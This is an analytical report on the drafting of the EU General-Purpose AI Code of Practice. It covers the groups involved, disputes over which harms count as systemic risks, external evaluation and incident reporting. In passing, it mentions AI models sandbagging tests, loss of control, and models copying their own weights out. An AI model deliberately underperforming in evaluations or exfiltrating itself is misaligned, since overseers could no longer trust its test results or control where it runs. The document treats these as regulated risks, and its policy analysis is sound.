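# AI-risk organisations and the drafting of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

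## The Code, its drafting process and the AI-risk groups that took part

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that sets out how AI developers can comply with part of the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. Thirteen independent experts wrote it over about nine months, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its Transparency and Copyright chapters are meant for all providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning companies that develop a model able to do a wide range of tasks and place it on the EU market. The Safety and Security chapter is meant only for the few providers with the most advanced models. It is the longest of the three chapters and the one that matters most to organisations worried about catastrophic harm from AI.

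### The law behind the Code

Article 53 of the Act applies to all general-purpose models. The European AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, summarises the duties in its *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024), which it used to recruit participants for the drafting. Providers must keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the authorities on request. They must also give information to "downstream" companies that build the model into their own products, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers that release a model under a free licence with public weights are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model presents a systemic risk.

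Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm tied to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models that carry this risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four: evaluating the model, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and keeping the model secure, both digitally and physically. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave.

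A model is presumed to fall into this stricter tier if its training used more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. A provider can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the tier, based on factors such as its number of users, its autonomy and the tools it can access. In *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025), a talk to AI-safety researchers, Siméon Campos, founder of the French non-profit SaferAI, put the threshold at roughly the scale of GPT-4. He added that some of the Code's drafters had publicly suggested raising it to 10^26, which would leave the AI Office with far fewer models to oversee.

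Articles 53 and 55 give little detail. Under EU product law, companies normally get the detail from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Laura Caroli's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis of the first draft for the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that legislators chose something else here because the duties would apply twelve months after the Act came into force. Standards take much longer than that, and the field of AI safety was too young to have settled practices to write down. Article 56 therefore provides for a code of practice, drawn up with companies, academics and civil society, to serve until standards exist.

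### What a signature gives a provider

A provider that signs the Code signals that it intends to follow it. The European Commission explains in its questions and answers on the Code that enforcement for signatories focuses on whether they follow it, which gives them less paperwork and more predictability. The AI Office also promised that for the first year, from 2 August 2025, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. The Commission has had the power to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

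Signatories can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but they do not get a presumption of conformity, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya pointed out in *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025). Companies that follow a harmonised standard do get that presumption, which means the regulator starts from the assumption that they obey the law. CSIS expected the practical effect to be similar if the Commission gave the Code "general validity" through a further legal act, but noted that the law reserves the formal presumption for standards.

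Refusing to sign the Code does not exempt a provider from Articles 53 and 55, and a non-signatory has to show compliance by other adequate means. The Commission maintains that the Code creates no obligation beyond the Act. This limited what anyone could ask for during the drafting, since even a good proposal needed some basis in the Act's text. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have since confirmed the Code as an adequate tool for showing compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

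### Who wrote and who commented

According to CSIS, the AI Office first leaned towards a closed drafting process, then opened it after public and political pressure. It issued its call for participants on 30 July 2024, with a deadline of 25 August, and ran a public consultation at the same time.

To take part in the drafting, civil society organisations needed a presence in the EU, a legitimate interest in the subject and some claim to represent a wider group. Academics and other independent experts needed only relevant expertise and could live anywhere, but they took part as individuals, not on behalf of an employer. An AI-safety researcher in California could therefore join more easily than a campaign group based there.

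Everyone admitted belonged to a plenary, which the AI Office divided into four working groups. Participants could join as many groups as they liked. Each group had one or two chairs and two vice-chairs (together "the chairs"). The AI Office picked them from the experts who volunteered.

| Working group | Subject | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert | Rishi Bommasani, Céline Castets-Renard |
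| 2 | Identifying and assessing systemic risks | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
| 3 | Technical measures against systemic risks | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| 4 | Providers' internal risk management and governance | Marietje Schaake | Markus Anderljung, Anka Reuel |

The nine people in groups 2 to 4 wrote the Safety and Security chapter. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they describe themselves as appointed "to lead the drafting". Participants could not draft the text or vote on it. They could speak in working-group meetings or send written comments, usually within two weeks of a draft, and the chairs decided whether and how to use them. In its call, the European AI Office promised that the final text would reflect the submissions "as far as possible", which left the chairs wide discretion. The chairs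 were unpaid, had to declare their interests and could have no financial stake in the result. Because providers would have to apply the Code, they also met the chairs in separate workshops.

The first plenary met online on 30 September 2024, and the chairs published a first draft on 14 November. CSIS noted that this draft had measures and sub-measures but no performance indicators yet, and that it included open questions for participants, including who should qualify as an outside evaluator. Comments closed on 28 November. A second draft followed on 19 December and a third on 11 March 2025, which was open for comment until 30 March, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs told participants that their feedback had brought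 about "substantial changes". This is good evidence that comments mattered in general, but it doesn't link any change to a particular commenter.

The final version was due in early May but came two months late. Euronews (2025) reported the delay and the Commission's plan for a workshop to persuade companies to sign. In those last months, Caroli and Uuk (2025) write in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, the experts worked "together with the EU AI Office" to accommodate industry's concerns as far as they could. The chairs wrote the Code, but some of the late changes may therefore owe as much to the AI Office as to them. Participants saw an overview of the final text at a closing plenary on 3 July, a week before publication.

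The European Commission's pages give different figures for how many people took part. *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) reported nearly 1,000 attendees at the first meeting and almost 430 submissions to the consultation. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which describes the process as of March 2025, gives both "nearly 1000" and "more than 1000". *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), released the day the Code was published, gives over 1,000 stakeholders. The Commission's questions and answers now give over 1,400 participants, more than 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. The Commission does not explain the differences, but the figures probably count different things. The lowest covers the eligible people who answered the call in August 2024, and the highest covers the whole process and includes member states' representatives.

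Individual experts and academics made up more than two-thirds of participants at the first plenary, according to CSIS, while industry made up 21 percent and model providers 4 percent. That leaves at most about 8 percent for civil society, rightsholders and everyone else. These figures don't measure how well the AI-risk camp was represented, because a researcher who shared its concerns would most likely have been counted among the individual experts.

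### The AI-risk groups

The Commission's announcement of the first plenary gave the chairs' names and biographies but only totals for participants. Information about what a particular organisation did therefore has to come mostly from its own people, and the record is uneven.

The evidence of participation is strongest for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit with an office in Brussels. FLI aims to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies, especially AI, and is best known for a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Risto Uuk, its head of EU policy and research, led its work on the Code. He is also writing a doctorate at KU Leuven on how to assess and mitigate systemic risks from general-purpose models. Caroli and Uuk state that FLI was among the participating stakeholders, but do not say which working groups it joined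 or which changes it asked for.

FLI was also a publisher. It runs a website on the AI Act that has the Code's text, machine translations (the official version exists only in English) and a plain-language summary, its *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Uuk also writes a fortnightly newsletter on the Act, which had more than 45,000 subscribers in July 2025. For many people outside Brussels, this was probably the easiest way to follow the drafting. It gave a group with strong views on the outcome a large audience, which is different from helping to draft the text.

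SaferAI works on risk management, the methods that industries such as aviation and nuclear power use to identify hazards and keep them within set limits. It advises governments and companies, and grades AI companies' published safety policies. Campos, who knows the Code in detail, called the drafting process a major success and "highly expert-driven", with the evaluation group METR and the research institute RAND among those involved. He did not describe SaferAI's part in it, but said that SaferAI had earlier published a framework combining AI companies' practices with conventional risk management, and that the Code had since largely improved on it. The Code does resemble that framework, but the ideas come from older industries, and anyone trained in risk management could have brought them.

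Campos also worked with academics and others on *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which compared the safety measures in the third draft with what leading AI companies already did or had promised to do. Such comparisons bear on the objection that a measure is impractical, since a company has trouble calling it unworkable when a competitor already follows it. Campos was open about SaferAI's own interest in the Code. He named risk modelling and risk estimation as the areas where the Code would create most demand for new methods, and said that SaferAI works on both.

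Four other organisations are close to these two in outlook. The Future Society is a non-profit that works on AI governance in Europe and the United States. Pour Demain is a think tank that began in Switzerland and has a presence in Brussels. CeSIA, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, does research, teaching and policy work on AI risk in France. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, covers AI and other emerging technologies. The Commission's announcement of the first plenary mentions none of them. There is no known published account of CeSIA or the Centre for Future Generations taking part in the drafting, and their general concern with AI risk is no reason to list them as participants.

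### What the chairs brought with them

The biographies that the Commission published in September 2024, reprinted by IEU Monitoring (2024), show that several of the Code's drafters came from the same field as the groups sending comments. Privitera founded the KIRA Center, an AI policy non-profit in Berlin, and was lead writer of the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, a review backed by 30 countries. Rajkumar co-founded the UK's AI Safety Institute, and Zacherl helped build its research team. Anderljung had been deputy director of GovAI, which researches the governance of advanced AI. Bengio, a deep learning pioneer and Turing Award winner, had signed FLI's pause letter a year and a half before the AI Office appointed him.

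Lobbying is therefore only one possible reason why the safety chapter matches the positions of FLI or SaferAI. Bengio or Anderljung would hardly have needed a written comment from FLI to take loss of human control seriously. The appointments themselves may have given such views some influence, but the AI Office needed people who could handle highly technical submissions on frontier models. Campos remarked that few people know the subject and even fewer know how to manage its risks, so almost any competent panel would have drawn on the same small community.

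The nine safety chairs also had different backgrounds. Schaake spent ten years in the European Parliament working on trade, foreign and technology policy. Ziosi's doctoral work included algorithmic bias, and Samwald is a professor at a medical university who uses AI to speed up research.

The companies are another possible source of the Code's measures. Several had published safety frameworks before the third draft. Caroli and Uuk report that the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' association, acknowledged in early 2025 that the Code largely matched industry best practice, while CSET judged that the finished safety chapter went far beyond current practice. Both can be true if different companies followed different best practices and none followed them all, which is how Campos describes the industry before the Code. So even where an AI-risk group had asked for a measure, the chairs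 may have taken it from a developer's own policy.

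## Which harms count as systemic risks

For each systemic risk it identifies, a signatory must write scenarios of how the harm could come about, test the model, estimate the risk and decide whether that risk is acceptable. The safety chapter requires none of this for harms that don't count as systemic risks. The dispute over the Code's list of risks was therefore about where AI companies would have to spend their effort, and much of it concerned one sentence in the AI Act.

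### The definition

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) reprints Article 3(65) of the AI Act above the final list of risks. Under that article, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because the most advanced models keep improving, a capability that only the best models had in 2024 may be ordinary by 2026, and the definition leaves open whether the risk attached to it then stops being systemic.

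The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach (roughly how many people and businesses use them) or through harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Reasonably foreseeable harm is enough, so a provider can't wait for an incident before it acts.

Finally, the harm must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the model's developer through the companies that build products on it to the people who use those products. A general-purpose model differs from a single faulty product because one defect in the model can appear in thousands of applications.

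The definition explicitly mentions fundamental rights. Recital 110, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, also mentions harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy. Recitals help courts interpret the articles but cannot override them, so the recital did not settle which harms count. The phrase "specific to" in the definition is ambiguous. Very few harms qualify if it means "found only with", but many do if it means "characteristic of" or "made worse by".

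### Four versions of the list

The chairs changed their list of systemic risks between the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) and the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024). They changed it again in the third draft, which the European Commission published.

| Version | Risks on the main list | Other risks |
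|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Signatories "may identify" more, such as major accidents or mass privacy violations |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; large-scale harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight | Signatories commit to considering others, including privacy violations and child sexual abuse material |
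| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; harmful manipulation; loss of control | A separate list "for potential consideration", now including discrimination |
| Final text, July 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | A duty to look for other systemic risks, starting from five broad types |

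The second draft made automated AI research part of loss of human oversight and kept large-scale illegal discrimination on the list of systemic risks. The chairs also published their considerations for choosing the risks. Some came directly from Article 3(65), and others concerned the nature of the harm, such as how fast it spreads and whether it can be reversed. The rest were practical: whether major international frameworks recognise the risk, whether a model provider can assess it, and whether anyone has shown how to do so.

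The AI Office added a note to the second draft saying that the list of systemic risks might belong in its guidelines instead, because the term has to mean the same thing for every provider, including those that never sign the Code. The AI Office was already unsure, three months before the dispute became public, that a voluntary code was the right place to decide which risks count.

In the third draft, the chairs moved discrimination to the optional list, alongside privacy, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. They said they had "sharpened" the main list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They considered some of the dropped risks serious, but thought other parts of the AI Act and other EU laws dealt with them better. In their explanation, they did not attribute the change to any company or group.

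The chairs also changed "loss of human oversight" back to "loss of control" because stakeholders had found the original label clearer. This is one of the few edits that the chairs expressly attributed to feedback, though they didn't name the stakeholders.

### The argument for leaving discrimination out

The reasoning behind the shorter list is clearest in CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), which sets it out in order to attack it. CDT, the Center for Democracy and Technology, campaigns for human rights in technology policy and has an office in Brussels. With its unstated step filled in, the argument runs:

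1. A risk is systemic only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities.
2. A risk is specific to those capabilities only if it results from what the most advanced models can do and weaker models cannot.
3. Discrimination does not result from this, because much weaker models discriminate too.
4. Discrimination is therefore not a systemic risk, however much harm it does.

Eight people who had negotiated the AI Act rejected this in a March 2025 letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. Seven were current or former members of the European Parliament, and the eighth had represented the member states' governments during Spain's presidency of the Council. They argued that the chairs had confused the test for designating a model with the risks that the model then poses.

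The negotiators argued that advanced capabilities help decide whether a model enters the stricter tier. The Commission can also put a model there because of its reach. Once a model is in the tier, its provider must assess risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, and doesn't first have to trace each one to an advanced capability. The negotiators compared this with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. A platform comes under that law's strictest rules because of its size, but it must then assess harms that also occur on small platforms.

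They also argued that a code of practice could not narrow what Parliament and the governments had agreed, because EU case law reserves the essential rules of a law to the legislature. They asked Virkkunen to reject the Code, if necessary, rather than accept one that narrowed the law.

The letter's argument from the structure of the Act is strong. It would be odd for the Commission to designate a model because millions of people use it, and then excuse the provider from every harm that comes from wide use rather than advanced capabilities. CDT found a similar oddity in the rules on serious incidents. These incidents include breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, so a provider would have to report such a breach without having had to look for the risk beforehand.

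But the negotiators' reading gives very little effect to the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" in Article 3(65)'s definition of systemic risk. They may well have meant what they later said they meant, but a court would start from the text they passed, and a letter written afterwards has no legal force. The chairs' reading was defensible, but it was not the only one open to them, and they had worked with a broader list for two drafts.

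CDT also challenged the factual premise, citing research on dialect prejudice which found that larger language models can understand African American English better and yet be more prejudiced against its speakers. In comments on the first draft, CDT Europe had cited similar evidence on privacy, that larger models memorise more of their training data, which can include personal information. These findings show that some rights risks can grow as models do, which is enough if "specific to" means "made worse by", but they don't show that only the most advanced models discriminate or leak data.

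The chairs' other reason, that existing laws address these harms better, is the weaker of the two. CDT reviewed those laws and found gaps. Most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to AI systems, meaning finished products, and a product built on a powerful model may not fall into any regulated category. Only public authorities and some private bodies have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. Whether the General Data Protection Regulation covers a model depends on a case-by-case judgement of whether the model is anonymous. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the Digital Markets Act doesn't require them.

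These gaps matter most when the fault is in the model itself. A small company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model can test the tool for bias, but it usually cannot retrain the model. CDT pointed out that the draft also didn't require model providers to tell such companies how they had checked their training data for bias.

### Who wanted which risks

Rights groups were unhappy with the list well before the third draft. CDT Europe complained that the first draft favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over harms that were already happening. It criticised loss of control in particular as vague, and saw no clear evidence that current or imminent models added much to the danger from biological or cyber weapons. It argued that companies have limited capacity, so work on speculative risks would take capacity away from work on bias.

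It asked the chairs to drop the words "large-scale" and "illegal" from the entry on discrimination, because small minorities also need protection and EU law does not cover every ground on which people suffer discrimination. It also asked them to add sexual abuse imagery, privacy violations and mass surveillance to the list, and either to put the risks with the strongest evidence first or to state that the order had no significance. In the second draft, the chairs kept both words in the discrimination entry and excluded intentional misuse. In the third, they took the entry off the main list.

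Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, made a similar complaint for different reasons. In *EU AI Act* (2024), it argued that the first draft nearly missed the most likely source of large-scale harm, which was unintentional damage from immature AI products used in important places. Its example was a failure in AI-generated code that leads to an outage like the one caused by CrowdStrike's faulty software update in 2024. It also noted that the chairs' categories resembled those in large developers' own safety policies. This made agreement easier, but it meant that a few companies had framed the problem for everyone.

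Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025), written after the third draft, called cyber offence by far the most concrete of the four remaining risks and loss of control closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard. It suggested moving the three risks other than cyber offence to the optional list until the next review, partly because small developers who rely on shared research had no accepted method of showing that they had assessed these risks properly. Hugging Face was judging the evidence as it stood in March 2025, but the chairs had already taken a different approach to uncertainty. In the final text, Samwald and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess. Signatories must consider how future models are likely to develop as well as what present ones do.

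One would expect AI-risk groups such as FLI and SaferAI to want mandatory assessment of loss of control and weapons risks, but no public submission is known in which either asks the chairs for it. Both risks were on the first list, before participants had any draft to comment on, and were never removed, so these groups had less need to ask for them than to defend their place on the list.

The AI-risk organisations Pour Demain and The Future Society signed the rights groups' joint letter to Virkkunen, *Civil society's urgent warning* (5Rights Foundation, Ada Lovelace Institute and others, 2025). The signatories wanted fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images on the main list, and did not ask the chairs to remove anything from it. CDT Europe had started a dispute over priorities in its comments on the first draft, but by spring 2025 at least some organisations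 on both sides were asking for a longer list.

Their letter also contains some of the best evidence of how companies may have shaped the list without asking for a particular edit. It quotes an argument that the change would make compliance "as easy as possible" by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used, and refers to the chairs' own explainer. The signatories replied that all but one of the frameworks in that explainer failed to deal meaningfully with human rights and child sexual abuse content, and that Meta's and Google's left out bias and discrimination. If the chairs started from existing practice, they would have ended up with a list much like the third draft's. The signatories feared that the chairs were "under huge pressure" to shrink the Code so that more companies would sign.

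Providers had an interest in a short list, since each entry means more evaluations. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, argues generally that provisions going beyond the Act use up "finite risk management resources" without clear added value. CDT Europe had made a similar argument about limited capacity, but disagreed about which risks were a poor use of it.

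### Manipulation as a test case

The argument that discrimination isn't a systemic risk because weaker models also pose it would exclude harmful manipulation too, yet manipulation stayed on the main list throughout. Weak models can write thousands of misleading posts, and people ran disinformation campaigns long before large language models existed.

The chairs dealt with this by narrowing the definition of manipulation. The first draft included disinformation, loss of trust in the media and even the oversimplification of knowledge. The third draft defined it as distorting people's behaviour, especially over several turns of conversation, so that they make decisions they would not otherwise have made and suffer significant harm on a large scale. The final text focuses on the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.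 The link with advanced capabilities is plausible, because a model that can hold a long conversation and adapt to the user is better at this kind of manipulation than an older one.

Manipulation differs from discrimination in that it takes skill, so a more capable model is likely to be better at it. Discrimination is usually a defect, and better models might have less of it, though the dialect research is a reason not to count on that. The chairs could also have narrowed discrimination in the same way, for example to biases that grow with scale or are harder to detect in more capable models. Instead they took it off the main list but kept "discriminatory bias" among the model tendencies that can give rise to systemic risk.

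The manipulation category also had critics. Hugging Face saw no convincing evidence that the quality of the best models played a major part in misinformation on online platforms. It also objected to letting developers define "harmful" and "manipulation" themselves, because their commercial interests might conflict with public health. CDT Europe worried about free expression, since every political campaign tries to persuade people. Its objection applied mainly to the first draft's broad wording, and the later definitions partly address it.

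### What the final text restored

Under the final Code, every signatory must treat four risks as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It must also search for others by listing five types of possible systemic risk: those to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then examines the nature and sources of the listed risks and decides which are systemic.

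Samwald and colleagues give examples that signatories must draw upon when they make this list. The examples include non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, democratic processes, child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images, public mental health and the concentration of power. The sources of risk now also include capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights", which the chairs added after the third draft. Requiring signatories to draw upon the examples is a clear improvement on giving them a list "for potential consideration".

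The narrow reading still applies at the last step, though, because one of the three essential characteristics of a systemic risk is that it is specific to high-impact capabilities. A provider whose model marks down job applicants with foreign-sounding names has to put discrimination on its list and examine it. If it then concludes that older models do the same, it can decide that the risk isn't systemic, and the scenarios, tests and acceptance criteria no longer apply. The AI Office may disagree, but the provider makes the first decision, which it can't do for loss of control.

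The rights groups therefore regained a duty to consider the risks that concern them, but not the guarantee of a full assessment. A full assessment is guaranteed only where a rights violation is part of one of the four specified risks. The clearest case is manipulation that exploits people because of a protected characteristic such as ethnicity or disability.

Even the risks the Code specified left signatories with questions of interpretation. In March 2026 the Signatory Taskforce, which the Commission runs for companies that have signed, discussed manipulation at its third meeting. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, participants discussed how to identify scenarios in which manipulation could occur. They also considered how to forecast when models would reach more dangerous levels of capability, possibly by combining several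 companies' estimates into an industry-wide one. Eight months after the Code was published, signatories were still working out what to look for when they assessed manipulation, much as Hugging Face had expected.

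## What companies must test, report and publish

The Code sets out how a signatory must test its model for systemic risks, what it must report to the AI Office and what it must publish. The chairs rewrote several of these duties between drafts, and most disputes were about how much people outside the company could see.

### From testing to release

Under the final text by Samwald and colleagues, a company training a model that will be more capable than any on the EU market first needs a Framework, its general policy for managing systemic risks. The Framework defines risk tiers, which are measurable levels of capability, and describes the protections the company will need at each tier. The company must approve the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. It must then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business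 days.

During training, the company runs quick, often automated tests at points chosen in advance, such as each time it has used a certain amount of computing power. It does the full assessment before release. For each risk, the company compares the results with its tiers, leaving a margin for whatever the tests missed. Testers have to draw out everything the model can do, for instance by giving it tools or training it further, because a criminal might do the same. They must also guard against sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms in a test. The chairs consider 20 business days enough for most tests. If a risk is unacceptable, the company has to add protections and repeat the assessment before it goes ahead.

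The company must also bring in independent evaluators. Models similar to one already on the market are exempt, but a model that outperforms all others will rarely qualify. If the company has not already found evaluators, it may need to spend another 20 business days advertising for them, so the search and the tests could take eight weeks if done one after the other.

By the day of release, the company gives the AI Office a Model Report, its account of the model's risks. The report contains the company's reasons for finding the risks acceptable, the test results, any available reports from outside evaluators, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Campos thought the samples were a clever and easy way to check that a company hadn't rigged its tests. When an audience member asked how the AI Office would know the samples were random, he answered that a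 company that cheated systematically would probably get caught at some point.

The AI Office does not have to approve the model. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs said they made the report due at release, not before, because providers worried about anything that looked like an approval procedure. A company acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version straight away. After release, the company may have to publish a summary. It must also update the report at least every six months while the model is among its most capable, unless the model hasn't changed or a better one is about to replace it.

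### External evaluation

The AI Act requires providers to evaluate their models, but does not require them to let anyone else do it. According to the news site The Decoder, the first draft of the Code required signatories to "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and suitable third parties.

Some participants asked for stricter rules, while others wanted external assessment to be voluntary. Providers told the chairs that there were still few qualified assessors, that external assessment might be unnecessary and burdensome, and that it could become an approval regime in practice. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* limited the requirement for external assessment to cases where the provider could not show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the EU market, or lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself.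 A provider that searched in good faith and found no assessor could rely on its own tests. A provider could also reject the assessors' conclusions if it recorded the disagreement in its Model Report.

The European Commission's third draft made external assessment before release the default "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe". The law firm Slaughter and May reported that tech industry bodies called this "burdensome".

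The most detailed known statement of the providers' case is *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, which Microsoft filed. The company's German subsidiary sent it to the economics ministry on 8 April 2025, according to an entry in the German parliament's lobby register (*EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)*, 2025). The paper argues that Recital 114 of the Act lets providers choose between internal and external testing. It also argues that the science of evaluation is young, that few outsiders are qualified to assess these risks, and that nobody had yet settled how to tell whether an external test was valid.

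Microsoft therefore wanted the Code to encourage external assessment rather than require it, and only if the model posed additional risk, the provider lacked the expertise to assess it and a qualified assessor was available. The second draft had required external assessment if either of the first two conditions was met. Microsoft's version required both, and a company with a large evaluation team would almost never meet both.

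Soder and Oueslati (2025) answered the industry's objections in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*. Lisa Soder works at the think tank Interface and Amin Oueslati at The Future Society, one of the AI-risk groups. They argued that a provider that relies on internal testing both designs the tests and judges the results. Testers of general-purpose models have wide discretion over method, so a company could bias the result without breaking any rule. They cited Enron, Wirecard and Boeing as companies whose internal checks had failed.

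They also challenged the claim that the field was too young for a mandate. The Digital Services Act requires yearly outside audits of the largest platforms, even though those auditors were also new to the work. A mandate, they argued, would create the demand that new evaluation organisations need to enter the market. It would also help small European companies, which build on models from much more powerful suppliers and cannot demand certificates from them the way a car manufacturer can from its suppliers.

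The conflict of interest is the best of these arguments, because the Code lets the provider decide how much risk is acceptable. Microsoft was right that evaluators were scarce, but that is a reason for an exception when none is available, as Soder and Oueslati proposed. The legal point is harder to settle. Testing may be internal or external "as appropriate", which Microsoft could read as leaving the choice to the provider. The chairs read it as allowing them to specify when external assessment is appropriate.

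In the final text, Samwald and colleagues kept the duty. Independent evaluators must test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to the provider's own tests, unless one of two conditions applies:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to that risk.
- The provider fails to appoint qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

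The search period of twenty business days matches the four weeks that Soder and Oueslati had asked for. This may be a coincidence, since four weeks is an obvious length for a public call. They had also wanted a stricter rule, with a failed search as the only exemption.

Evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned, experience of testing models, and adequate information security. They must agree to protect trade secrets if they need access to them. The provider must give them enough time, computing power and access to the model, including, where appropriate, a version with its safeguards removed. Evaluators cannot depend on the provider financially or be under its control. The provider still chooses them, however, and explains its choice in the Model Report. In the second draft, the chairs planned for the AI Office to recognise suitable assessors. Soder and Oueslati wanted an accreditation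 scheme, but the final chapter does not include one. Campos noted that evaluators have traditionally had little bargaining power, since a company can stop working with a critical one. He expected the Code to reduce this problem but not remove it.

The chairs also narrowed the required role of external evaluators. The third draft called for external "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations", but the final text requires only the model evaluations. Evaluators might find that a model can help someone make a pathogen, but no one has to ask them whether the company's estimate of the resulting danger is sound or whether the company should release the model.

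Testing after release was less controversial, and few participants objected to it in the first draft. Under the final text, providers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the released model and to a version with the fewest safeguards. Providers cannot retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can normally delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days. An indicator in the second draft had mentioned 60 days.

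### The exemption for "similarly safe" models

Companies often release a large model together with smaller, cheaper versions. Campos said, for example, that if Anthropic shows that Opus, its largest model, is safe and applies similar protections to Sonnet and Haiku, it has little left to do for those two. Under the exemption, a provider does not have to obtain an external evaluation, give evaluators access after release or publish a summary.

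To use it, a provider compares the new model with a "safe reference model" that it knows well enough to assess. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. The provider must also not foresee any materially different way the harm could happen, or know of any other difference that would materially increase the risk. The comparison is made separately for each risk, so a model that is better than its predecessor at hacking but no better at manipulation could need outside testers for cyber offence but not for manipulation.

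The weakness is in the choice of reference model. A reference model must either have gone through the Code's full assessment or have been on the market before the Code was published, so an older model can serve as the standard of safety without having met the Code's requirements. There must be no reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable, but this is a much weaker requirement than a full assessment. The problem shrinks as new models become more capable than those of mid-2025, because a model normally cannot use a less capable one as its reference.

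### Serious incidents and near misses

Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The second draft left them to judge what that meant. It also told them to concentrate on incidents that are easier to identify, such as deaths and damage to infrastructure, and left breaches of fundamental rights out of that group. Samwald and colleagues replaced this with fixed deadlines, which apply save in exceptional circumstances:

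| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights or the model copying itself out | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

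The time limit for reporting an incident starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The provider must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and submit a final report within 60 days of the resolution. It must also look for incidents in sources such as police reports, the press and social media, and tell customers and other outsiders where they can report them.

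The second draft encouraged providers to report near misses, situations in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. *Key Considerations* objects to the third draft's "obligations" to track and report them, arguing that their scope was unclear and that the Act covers only confirmed incidents. Campos argued the opposite, citing the history of aviation. Engineers had concentrated on mechanical failures until they learned from reports of accidents and near misses that people caused most of the trouble, for instance by reacting badly under stress.

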